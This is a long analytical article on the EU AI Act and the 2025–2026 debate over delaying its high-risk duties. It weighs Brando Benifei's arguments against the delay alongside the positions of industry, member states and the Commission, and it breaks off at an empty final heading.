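# Brando Benifei's opposition to delaying and weakening the EU AI Act

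## What does the AI Act require, and what would a delay change?

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, was one of two rapporteurs who steered the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, through Parliament. He has since opposed attempts to delay and weaken it. Benifei acted for the Internal Market Committee and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache for the Civil Liberties Committee. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Benifei said that a new AI Office would help companies "to start complying with the rules before they enter into force". Later that year he became co-chair of the parliamentary working group that monitors the Act's implementation, as Kroet reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European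 Parliament's AI overseers* (2024). He told the news service MLex that early missteps might be "disastrous". His co-chair, the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, supported a possible delay of parts of the Act, according to IAPP's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*.

Governments and companies began pressing for such a delay in 2025, and that November the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed one. How much it would change depends on which duties it postpones and on what happens to the systems companies sell in the meantime.

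### The duties and their original dates

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, with stricter rules for uses that can do more harm. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, only under strict duties. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and border control. Others are product-embedded, which means the AI is itself a product, or a safety part of one, that existing EU safety laws already covered, such as a medical device (Annex I lists those laws). Some lower-risk systems carry only transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, and the Act leaves most of the rest alone. Providers of general-purpose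 AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate set of rules.

Most of the work the AI Act requires of companies concerns high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must assess and reduce the system's risks, and train and test it on data that meet quality criteria and have been checked for bias. It must also write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, make the system accurate and robust, and have a quality management system. Before the first sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need an outside body for this assessment, while providers of other systems, such as hiring tools, do it themselves. Once the system is on the market, the provider must keep monitoring it and report serious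 incidents.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Its general start date was 2 August 2026, with the bans coming earlier, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) set out. (Parliament's press release gave high-risk systems 36 months. In the published Act only the product-embedded ones have that long.)

| Duties | Original start | Start under the Commission's proposal |
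|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| Product-embedded high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 |

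By late 2025 the 2026 date looked hard to meet, mostly because of missing infrastructure. The Act's requirements are general. For example, a system must be suitably accurate, but the Act gives no figure. Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, are supposed to fill in the detail, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies. Those standards were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act and the bodies meant to certify systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal usually known as the AI omnibus, gives these gaps as the main reason for new dates. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, lists the same bottlenecks.

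Providers can legally comply with the Act without the standards, which are voluntary. But a provider would have to guess what an inspector might accept, and perhaps redo the work once the standard arrived. A manufacturer that needs an outside certificate has a worse problem, because nobody can issue one until certifying bodies are designated. A provider that assesses its own hiring software faces extra cost and uncertainty, which is a weaker reason for delay.

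### Three meanings of "stop the clock"

People have used "stop the clock" for quite different proposals, and an objection to one of them may not touch the others.

The most sweeping delay would pause the whole Act, including duties unrelated to the missing standards. It would last indefinitely unless legislators also set a restart date. It could also affect the rules for general-purpose models, for which companies have had a voluntary Code of Practice since July 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and McNamara welcomed that code as a "first level of protection" but had fears about its implementation.

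A narrower idea is to postpone only the high-risk duties until the standards are ready. This best fits the stated problem, which is that companies can't comply sensibly without standards. Some of the telecoms industry wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were ready. But nobody would know the start date in advance, and any delay in the standards would also delay the duties.

The remaining option is to postpone the high-risk duties to fixed dates. Companies and regulators can then plan, and the standards bodies have a deadline. If the standards bodies miss it, the duties will begin without the standards whose absence justified the delay, and someone will probably ask for another delay.

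### What the Commission proposed

Under the AI omnibus, the Commission would adopt a decision confirming that adequate support for compliance was available. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would begin six months after that decision, and duties for product-embedded systems twelve months after it. Even without a decision, the duties would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for product-embedded ones, so the longest possible delays were sixteen and twelve months respectively. The stand-alone duties would begin before the December 2027 deadline only if the Commission adopted its decision before June 2027.

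The European Commission also counted common specifications (technical rules it can adopt itself) and its own guidelines as possible support, so the decision did not strictly depend on standards. This gave the Commission considerable discretion over the start date. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* described the result for businesses as a "moving target". Parliament and the member states later dropped the mechanism and kept the two outer dates as fixed start dates.

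Much of the proposal dealt with matters other than timing, including AI literacy. The original Act required providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission wanted instead to require itself and the member states to "encourage" such training, arguing that a uniform obligation did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. Deployers of high-risk systems would still have had to train their staff.

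The AI literacy change would also account for most of the savings. Niestadt cites Commission estimates that it would save businesses €222.75 million a year, out of at most €429.5 million for the whole AI omnibus. The later high-risk dates would save less, between €68 million and €204 million.

The registration requirement involved less money but was more contested. A system in an Annex III area can avoid the high-risk duties if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. Under the original Act, the provider had to document that conclusion and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission's proposal would have kept the documentation, which authorities could request, but abolished the registration. However, an authority can hardly request documentation for a system it doesn't know exists. The Jacques Delors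 Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) weighs the expected saving, €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, against the loss of oversight. Those figures imply about 1,500 registrations a year, which hardly seems a serious burden on European industry.

Mid-sized firms, those just above the EU's size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises, would have received some of the relief that the Act already gave to smaller ones. They could have used simplified technical documentation and would have had the lower ceiling on fines. The requirements for their AI systems would have stayed the same.

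One change would centralise more of the enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would become the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, except those tied to Annex I products. It would also supervise AI within very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would supervise a CV-screening tool sold by the developer of the chatbot model it runs on, while a national authority would normally supervise a similar tool that a start-up built on another company's model. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill internally.

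The remaining large change concerned sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health. Checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission wanted to extend this exception to deployers, and to all other AI systems and models, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation and deletion after use. This would let more companies check for discrimination but would also increase the number handling sensitive data.

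The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the amendments. It called them "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre disputes that description, and the Centre seems right at least about the dates. A conditional start, a fixed start and keeping the existing dates are different options, and the choice among them affects which systems the Act will ever cover.

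### A hiring tool first sold in November 2027

Suppose a company makes software for sorting job applicants' CVs, which is one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk use, and makes its first sale in November 2027.

Under the original calendar, the high-risk duties would by then have applied for fifteen months. The company would have had to complete the risk assessment, data checks, documentation and conformity assessment before selling any copies.

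With a start date of 2 December 2027, the company's November 2027 system is exempt even after the high-risk duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption comes from Article 111, which deals with systems already on the market. In the original wording, which activeMind.legal's *Article 111* reproduces, the Act applies to high-risk systems from before 2 August 2026 only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The AI omnibus replaced that cut-off with the new start date of the high-risk duties, as Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, noted.

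The exemption also covers copies sold later. The European Commission explained in the proposal that the exemption applies to the "type and model". Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may sell more without additional obligations, as long as the design remains unchanged. One sale in November 2027 could therefore exempt thousands of units sold in 2028 and 2029. The adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps this reading.

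A sixteen-month delay therefore also adds every stand-alone system that first reaches the market during those months to the exempt group. Legislators could have avoided this by postponing the duties but leaving the Article 111 cut-off at August 2026. The CV tool would then have had to comply from December 2027. The original Act already had this gap between cut-off and start date for product-embedded systems, whose duties were to begin a year after the cut-off.

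Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, made the same point about hiring software in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). She said such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if its provider never substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, added that the rule rewards companies for selling their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations.

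Calling older systems "outside the AI Act" is a little too strong, because the bans still apply to them, as do other laws on discrimination and data protection. Whether they stay exempt "indefinitely" depends on how long a company can sell software without changing it much. A recital of the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111* quotes, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification" and includes changes of intended purpose. It is less clear whether retraining the CV tool on new data would count, and the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in November 2025. The exemption will gradually disappear within a few years if most updates count, but it could last as long as the product if few do.

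Under a separate rule that the omnibus left unchanged, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. (Soares gives 31 December 2030, but that is the Act's deadline for certain large EU databases.) If the company had designed its CV tool for city councils, the exemption would end in August 2030. The Act sets no end date for the same tool if it was designed for private employers and is never significantly changed.

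## Who asked for a delay, and why?

In May 2025, the press began reporting that the Commission might postpone parts of the AI Act. By then the documents companies needed for compliance were running late. The Commission had missed its target of publishing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models by 2 May, three months before the rules for those models began. The European standards bodies had aimed to finish the harmonised standards in August 2025 and now expected to need until well into 2026. The guidance on banned practices had come out two days after the bans took effect, according to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025).

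### The ministers' meeting of 6 June 2025

Poland then held the rotating presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate EU laws. It put the idea to ministers in a discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). The paper's long table of suggestions included a "stop-the-clock" mechanism like the one the EU had just used for its sustainability laws. Legislators would postpone the start of a digital law if standards or other compliance tools were not available. The presidency attributed this suggestion to stakeholders and offered it "for further analysis". Thirteen industry associations had attended its roundtable on simplification that April.

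At the meeting in Luxembourg, Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the mechanism in public session, as Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reported. The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, went further and asked for two more years for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, according to Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, he asked for the two years only for some of those parts. He said companies needed the time to meet such complex requirements. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late. The Spanish minister, Óscar López, backed simplification but not deregulation: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

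Most governments said nothing because they had not had time to agree on a position at home, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules* (2025). The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, did take sides that month, calling it "confusing" that the Act would start without common standards. In July he wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

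Standerski explained the conditions of Poland's own request to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He opposed a blanket freeze and wanted dates to move only where compliance tools were missing. That could include the general-purpose model rules if the code was late. Those rules would start on 2 August, well before the Commission could propose an amendment, so he suggested an informal deal in which the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement them. Bertuzzi noted that companies help write the standards, so a postponement could encourage them to slow down. Standerski acknowledged that people disagreed about how to handle this risk. Some feared that a conditional date would never arrive, and others that a fixed six-month delay would change nothing.

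### What companies asked for

The US Chamber of Commerce supported the Polish idea on the day of the meeting. Writing for the Chamber, Helzer and Torres (2025) said the problem with the law "isn't just timing, it's substance". They objected to vague definitions of high-risk systems and to the duties on general-purpose models, most of which American companies develop.

CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, first focused on the general-purpose rules, telling the Commission in early June that their August start left companies too little time while the code was missing. By 26 June, Agence Europe reported, it wanted EU leaders to halt implementation until all the missing elements were in place. It argued that this would give developers legal certainty and a fair chance to comply. On 1 July, a group of European founders and investors also asked for a pause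 until the law was clear.

The best-known request followed on 3 July, when European business leaders sent von der Leyen an open letter asking for a "two-year 'clock-stop'" on both the high-risk duties and the general-purpose model rules. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. Nearly 50 executives signed at first, and the list now has 58 names, from companies including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Philips and TotalEnergies. Some of the companies had products directly at stake. Philips makes medical devices, Personio sells human resources software, and Mistral develops general-purpose models.

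The signatories said the two-year pause would give companies time for "reasonable implementation" and legislators time for "further simplification of the new rules". The first reason no longer holds once the standards are ready and companies have had time to apply them. The second is a request for a different law, and the pause would keep the existing one from taking effect while legislators wrote the new one.

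For at least one large company even this was too modest. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, refused to sign a letter asking for delay because it did not go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. He and the head of SAP wanted the Act revised. (Some press reports list Siemens among the July signatories, but the name on the letter is Siemens Energy, a separate company.)

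### The case at its strongest

The best argument for delay is that companies could not show compliance by following harmonised standards, as the Act intended, and inspectors would have had no agreed criteria either. Caroline Stage Olsen, the Danish digital minister, said in an October 2025 interview, reported by Stieffatre in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, "if they can't comply, what's the point? It's our fault if we're not ready".

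Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, explained the consequence to Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Without national authorities, nobody can designate the certifying bodies, and a medical device maker can't fix that itself.

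Advocates of delay added that early rules would cost small firms most, since much of the compliance work is the same whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand. That is plausible, but the figures they used are doubtful. Helzer and Torres cited the EU's own impact assessment for an initial cost of €300,000 to €400,000 for a small firm, plus €29,277 a year per system. In ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, business groups later cited the same assessment for costs of up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year. Niestadt, however, gives the assessment's maximum as €10,000. The gap probably depends on whether the total includes a quality management system, which a small firm may have to build from scratch. The Commission has since said that several of its original estimates may be too low.

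The business groups also cited a higher figure, €600,000, from a March 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Neither organisation was neutral, since Robert Kilian, who co-wrote the study, signed the July letter for the association, and General Catalyst leads the coalition that organised the letter. More than €200,000 of the total is for outside certification, which a start-up selling hiring software wouldn't need.

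Delay also mostly just postpones a fixed cost. It saves a small firm money mainly if the standards are ready by the new date, so that the firm doesn't have to do the work twice. Small firms seem to have seen it this way. Niestadt reports that in the Commission's autumn 2025 consultation, they asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than legal changes, while several larger business groups asked for new dates. However, SMEunited, an association of small businesses, wanted the high-risk duties to wait for standards and official guidance.

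Another weakness of the argument from missing infrastructure is that talk of delay can hold up the infrastructure further. At a roundtable in September 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, heard some member states call for suspending the high-risk duties, provided the pause was "limited and targeted". In its report, the group called the debate a "vicious circle", since governments that expect a pause may put off naming their authorities. A government could then cite its own missing authority as a reason for the pause.

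### How the Commission came round

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, told ministers at the June meeting that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were not ready in time. She also complained that the discussion had already made companies less willing to engage with the rules.

On 4 July, the day after the business leaders' letter, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period, saying "there is no stop the clock", IAPP reported. The rules for general-purpose models started on time four weeks later. But the Commission was still considering new dates for high-risk systems. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) cited a Politico interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission would decide by the end of August, depending on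 the standards.

The US government was also pressing the EU. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and the US Mission to the EU later asked the Commission to delete parts of the draft Code of Practice. In August, President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own economy, according to *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* by Kroet and Genovese.

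Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and central banker, had more influence inside the EU. His 2024 report on competitiveness had helped set the Commission's agenda. On 16 September 2025, Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, called for a pause in the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He did not object to the rules already in force, saying that the bans had "landed without major complications" and that the codes of practice had clarified companies' responsibilities.

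Draghi's request was therefore narrower than the July letter, but it had no end date. He also did not explain how anyone would learn the drawbacks of the duties before they applied. His figure for the cost of EU rules, a 20% increase in the price of data, concerned data protection law. He wanted enforcement to rest on "ex post assessment", judging systems by the risks they turn out to pose. That would be a large change for high-risk systems, because the Act requires providers to check them before the first sale.

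Six days later Yvo Volman, a Commission official, told a parliamentary committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." Kroet's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* treated this as a rejection of calls to "stop the clock". Taken literally, Volman's statement ruled out only a pause of the whole law, which Draghi had not requested.

By October, Denmark, which held the Council presidency, was arguing for a pause, with support from Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal. On 7 November, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report on a Commission draft that included a one-year grace period for companies already using high-risk systems. An unnamed EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the Act. Regnier now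 said that the Commission was considering options for delaying "targeted parts" but had not decided.

At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany settled on a one-year delay of the high-risk rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*). The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that the Act's uncertainties were slowing innovation while the United States and China led the AI race. Wildberger, whose argument in June was about late standards, now preferred to "first build the products" and then examine whether they were safe (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). This new argument would still apply after the standards arrived.

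The Commission published its proposal the next day. It cited late standards and missing authorities, and proposed a delay for stand-alone systems up to four months longer than France and Germany had requested.

| Who | Rules to postpone | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, June | High-risk duties; general-purpose model rules if the code was late | Until compliance tools were ready |
| Czechia, June | Parts of the Act not yet applying | Two years |
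| CCIA Europe, June | Implementation of the Act | Until all missing elements were in place |
| Business leaders' letter, July | High-risk duties and general-purpose model rules | Two years |
| Draghi, September | High-risk duties | Until the drawbacks were better understood |
| France and Germany, November | High-risk duties | One year |
| Commission, November | High-risk duties | Up to 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 for product-embedded ones |

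The proposal fits what Virkkunen said in June better than what Regnier said in July. Virkkunen had made postponement depend on the standards, which were still missing. It is harder to say how much American pressure contributed. The anonymous official's remark shows that the two sides talked, but the Commission did not change the start date for the rules on general-purpose models, which the US Chamber had complained about most. American companies did benefit from the later high-risk dates and from the extra six months for marking AI-generated content.

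### What industry still found missing

CCIA Europe welcomed the delay but also asked for changes that had nothing to do with late standards. In *Digital Omnibus* (2025), its statement on the day of the proposal, it regretted that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" and gives its provider extra duties. It also wanted to change the wording that extends EU copyright obligations to models trained abroad.

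Its other complaint was that companies might have only six to twelve months to prepare if the Commission declared the compliance tools ready early. CCIA Europe later asked for the proposal's two outer dates to become fixed deadlines. SMEunited instead wanted the start date tied to the standards, so industry groups disagreed on how the delay should work.

The European AI Forum, an umbrella group of national AI associations whose president had signed the July letter, was more worried about timing. Its *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) pointed out that the original duties would still begin in August 2026 unless Parliament and the Council adopted the new dates first. Companies would have to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed at the last moment.

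Some groups therefore wanted to separate the delay from other changes to the Act. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to settle the dates first and then examine whether the Act worked in practice. In their joint statement of March 2026, business associations asked for a standalone bill on the dates. They cited the sustainability laws, whose delay the Commission had proposed in February 2025 and Parliament had approved on 3 April. They also wanted products already covered by EU safety laws, including machinery and medical devices, to follow AI requirements set through those laws instead of the Act's high-risk regime. This demand caused one of the main disputes of the 2026 negotiations.

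## What are Benifei's arguments against delay, and how strong are they?

On 11 November 2025, eight days before the Commission published its proposal, Benifei and five other members of the European Parliament from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) wrote to Virkkunen. In the letter, the S&D Group's *Safeguarding Europe’s Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), they said that their group "firmly opposes any delay or 'stop the clock'" because a delay would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act was meant to prevent. They wanted the standards and the AI Office's guidance finished quickly instead.

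Benifei signed as "AI Act Rapporteur", but the letter sets out his group's position, and much of it concerns data protection. He seems to have published no detailed argument of his own about delaying the Act, either while governments and companies were asking for it between May and September 2025 or in the months after the Commission's proposal. In a plenary speech around mid-December, he said that the "digital regulatory framework needs to be fully applied" before other measures, according to a translation on a website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts. But he was talking about consumer protection, and someone who accepted a later start date could have said the same.

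In November 2025, Benifei and five other signatories rejected any delay. They mentioned standards as an alternative to a delay, not as a condition for accepting one. Public statements show less clearly whether he later changed his position. On 5 March 2026, Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that the shadow rapporteurs on the proposal wanted to delay the rules, but that doesn't show what Benifei himself thought. His amendments and votes that spring are better evidence.

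The group would consider streamlining that removed "unnecessary overlap and unjustified burden", but it would not compromise on Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, an undated piece written after the Act entered into force, Benifei described this assessment as something Parliament's negotiators had obtained for the public sector and for industries such as banking.

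### The dispute over the Code of Practice

Months before the Commission proposed any delay, Benifei had objected to changes in what Parliament and the Council had agreed, in a dispute over the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, providers of models with "systemic risk" must test them for large-scale harms and reduce those harms. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add other models.

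The AI Office published the third draft of the Code on 11 March 2025. Meyer (2025) compared it with the earlier drafts in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. In the first draft, providers had to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced this with large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, risks to democratic processes and fundamental rights appeared only on a list "for potential consideration". A provider could therefore follow the Code without checking whether its model discriminated on a large scale.

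On 25 March, Benifei was the first of eight signatories of a letter to Virkkunen about this draft. The others included Carme Artigas, who had led the AI Act negotiations for Spain's Council presidency, and current or former members of Parliament from the conservative, liberal, Green and Socialist groups. They wrote that making assessment of these risks optional "was never the intention" of the agreement. They called the reinterpretation "dangerous, undemocratic" and said it created legal uncertainty.

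The signatories called it dangerous because a widely used model could affect elections, spread illegal content or contribute to discrimination. They called it undemocratic because Parliament and the Council had agreed that systemic risks included risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They cited EU case law that reserves the essential rules of a subject to the legislature, and argued that experts drafting a voluntary code for the Commission had no authority to narrow those rules. They also thought the drafters had confused the question of which providers have extra duties with the question of which risks those providers must assess. A model's capabilities help decide whether its provider has the extra duties, but any provider that has them must assess all the systemic risks the Act covers.

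The drafters had some basis in the text. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which might exclude harms that weaker models cause just as easily. But the same definition names fundamental rights. It is hard to see how providers could be free to ignore that entire category, so the signatories' reading seems better.

Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and told Meyer afterwards that "there is space for improvement". In an interview with the Italian news agency Askanews, he also objected to the draft's provisions on copyright and on sharing technical and security information (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). When he and McNamara welcomed the finished Code in July, they called it a "compromise", Agence Europe reported. It was still unclear then whether the largest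 providers would sign.

### Reopening an agreed law

Benifei's complaint about the Code does not fully apply to the AI omnibus. The Commission sent the omnibus to Parliament and the Council, which may amend their own laws, so it did not bypass the legislature. In their letter of November 2025, the Socialists objected more narrowly that the Commission wanted to change the Act before it was fully in force and "without fact-based assessment". *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that more than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the consumer group BEUC, had warned Virkkunen that July that reopening or delaying the Act would undermine accountability. They saw no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work.

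The best example of this objection comes from Caroli, who advised Benifei during the original negotiations. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), she recalled that the Commission had wanted the Act to provide an "additional legal basis" for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. Parliament repeatedly refused, but the Commission kept trying until January 2024, when the negotiators were settling the recitals. The omnibus would now provide that legal basis. Caroli accepted that the Commission had neither the time nor the data for a proper impact assessment, but she noted that companies, which usually demand one for even minor proposals, had not complained this time.

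The case for waiting for practical experience does not apply in the same way to the start date. Legislators chose August 2026 on the assumption that companies would have standards to work with, and by late 2025 that assumption had proved wrong. Keeping the date until companies had gained experience would have put them through a problem that was already visible.

Some critics wanted to change much more of the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes legislators eventually made were "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they postponed burdens they should have reduced. But companies had not yet had to carry out the high-risk duties, so there was little direct evidence of how burdensome they would be or how much harm they would prevent. That seems a good reason for caution about changing the duties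 themselves, but a much weaker reason to insist on their original date.

Caroli wanted the Commission to put the postponement in a separate short bill, a "quick fix" that Parliament and the Council might have passed within a couple of months. They could then have debated sensitive data, AI literacy and registration without the pressure of a deadline. This would have met much of Benifei's objection to reopening the law, though not his group's rejection of any delay. The business associations that asked for a standalone bill in March 2026 wanted much the same procedure, for their own reasons.

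### Which option creates more uncertainty?

At a public debate around 2024, Benifei called for "a voluntary early adaptation process" so that companies would not be "left stranded", as he said had happened with the EU's data protection law (Alfieri, *European rules an added value also for companies*). A company that took this advice would have spent money preparing for a deadline that later moved, while a competitor that waited would have saved that money.

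Marianne Tordeux-Bitker of France Digitale, a lobby group for start-ups and their investors, told Sifted in May 2025 that businesses had been adapting to the Act for over a year and that reopening it was "completely contemptuous" of them. Benifei does not appear to have made this complaint about delay himself.

Some evidence suggests that the uncertainty was real. *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the proposed delay was slowing investment in compliance. It also reported experts' view that companies which moved early gained an advantage, so their preparation was probably not all wasted. Governments also complained that the Commission's plan lacked clear criteria, according to *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Even some that supported a pause were uneasy, and others asked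 what would happen if the amendments did not pass before August 2026.

Caroli also worried that if the negotiations overran, the original duties would apply for a few months and then stop, which would be worse for companies than either start date. Negotiators only reached their deal on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the deadline. For most of that winter and spring, a company selling hiring software could not know whether it would have to comply that summer.

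The best reply is that keeping the original date would also have created uncertainty. Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, told Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee on 26 January 2026 that without action, the EU would "simply run into this without legal certainty" (Andrews, *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, 2026). The hiring software company would have known when the rules would start to apply but not what an inspector would accept. Petri Salminen, the president of SMEunited, said small firms needed "clear rules and adapted tools before starting working towards compliance" (EUbusiness, *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness*, 2025).

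Caroli pointed out that the Act legally requires national enforcement authorities but not standards, so she held governments more responsible for the problem than the public debate suggested. This is a fair criticism of governments that asked for a delay but hadn't appointed their own authorities, though it does little to help a company trying to comply. By May 2026, Caroli herself wrote in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that starting the duties before the standards were finished was "widely deemed unworkable for industry".

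The Socialists' answer was to finish the standards faster. That would have been better than any delay, but by November 2025 it was no longer a realistic plan for August 2026. The standards bodies expected to need until well into 2026, and companies would then have needed time to redesign their systems and document the changes. The weakest part of the position is that the six signatories, including Benifei, did not say what should happen if the standards came late.

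Their point about uncertainty is much stronger against a conditional or last-minute postponement than against a fixed one passed early. Other members of Parliament drew that distinction. Aura Salla, a centre-right member, thought a short delay might help the EU "get our act together" but warned against constant back-and-forth, according to *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says* (Bertuzzi, 2025). McNamara said at an event in mid-2025 that "a delay is acceptable", IAPP reported, but he worried that a long one "deprives" the law of the momentum it needs to work. He didn't say how long was too long, so it is unclear whether he would then have accepted sixteen months.

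### Pressure from the United States

Benifei chairs Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. In March 2025 he told Meyer that he thought American pressure was behind the weaker Code, and that it was naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration "because it would never be enough". He also spoke to Askanews of a possible "caving into the U.S. political line". Both remarks were about the Code, but they apply to the delay too.

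Benifei's arguments about pressure on the EU make two claims, that the pressure exists and that giving in will not end it. The first is well supported. The US Chamber of Commerce openly backed the Polish proposal in June 2025, and Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* described the Commission as under pressure from the US, among others, when it published the omnibus. At the January 2026 hearing, McNamara said that many of the amendments mirrored requests from large American technology companies. He asked whether EU rules would now stand only until "powerful lobby groups" or powerful foreign states questioned them.

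Nikolay replied that the Commission had listened to the concerns of European businesses. A lot of evidence supports her. Airbus, Philips and Mistral asked for a two-year pause, and SMEunited and the European AI Forum welcomed the delay. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Socialist member, told the Commission that it should produce a record of why it had decided to revise the Act. Such a record might show how much the American requests influenced the decision. Even if they influenced it a lot, the standards would still have been missing. McNamara, who had earlier called a delay acceptable, seems to have seen no contradiction in distrusting the lobbying.

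Benifei's second claim is more useful for judging the delay because it is a prediction about what comes next. The US Chamber objected to the substance of the Act as well as its timing, so postponing the high-risk duties by sixteen months was never likely to satisfy it. The delay would therefore have been a poor way to placate Washington, though a government that simply wanted usable standards could still reasonably support it.

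### Does the Act hold back European AI?

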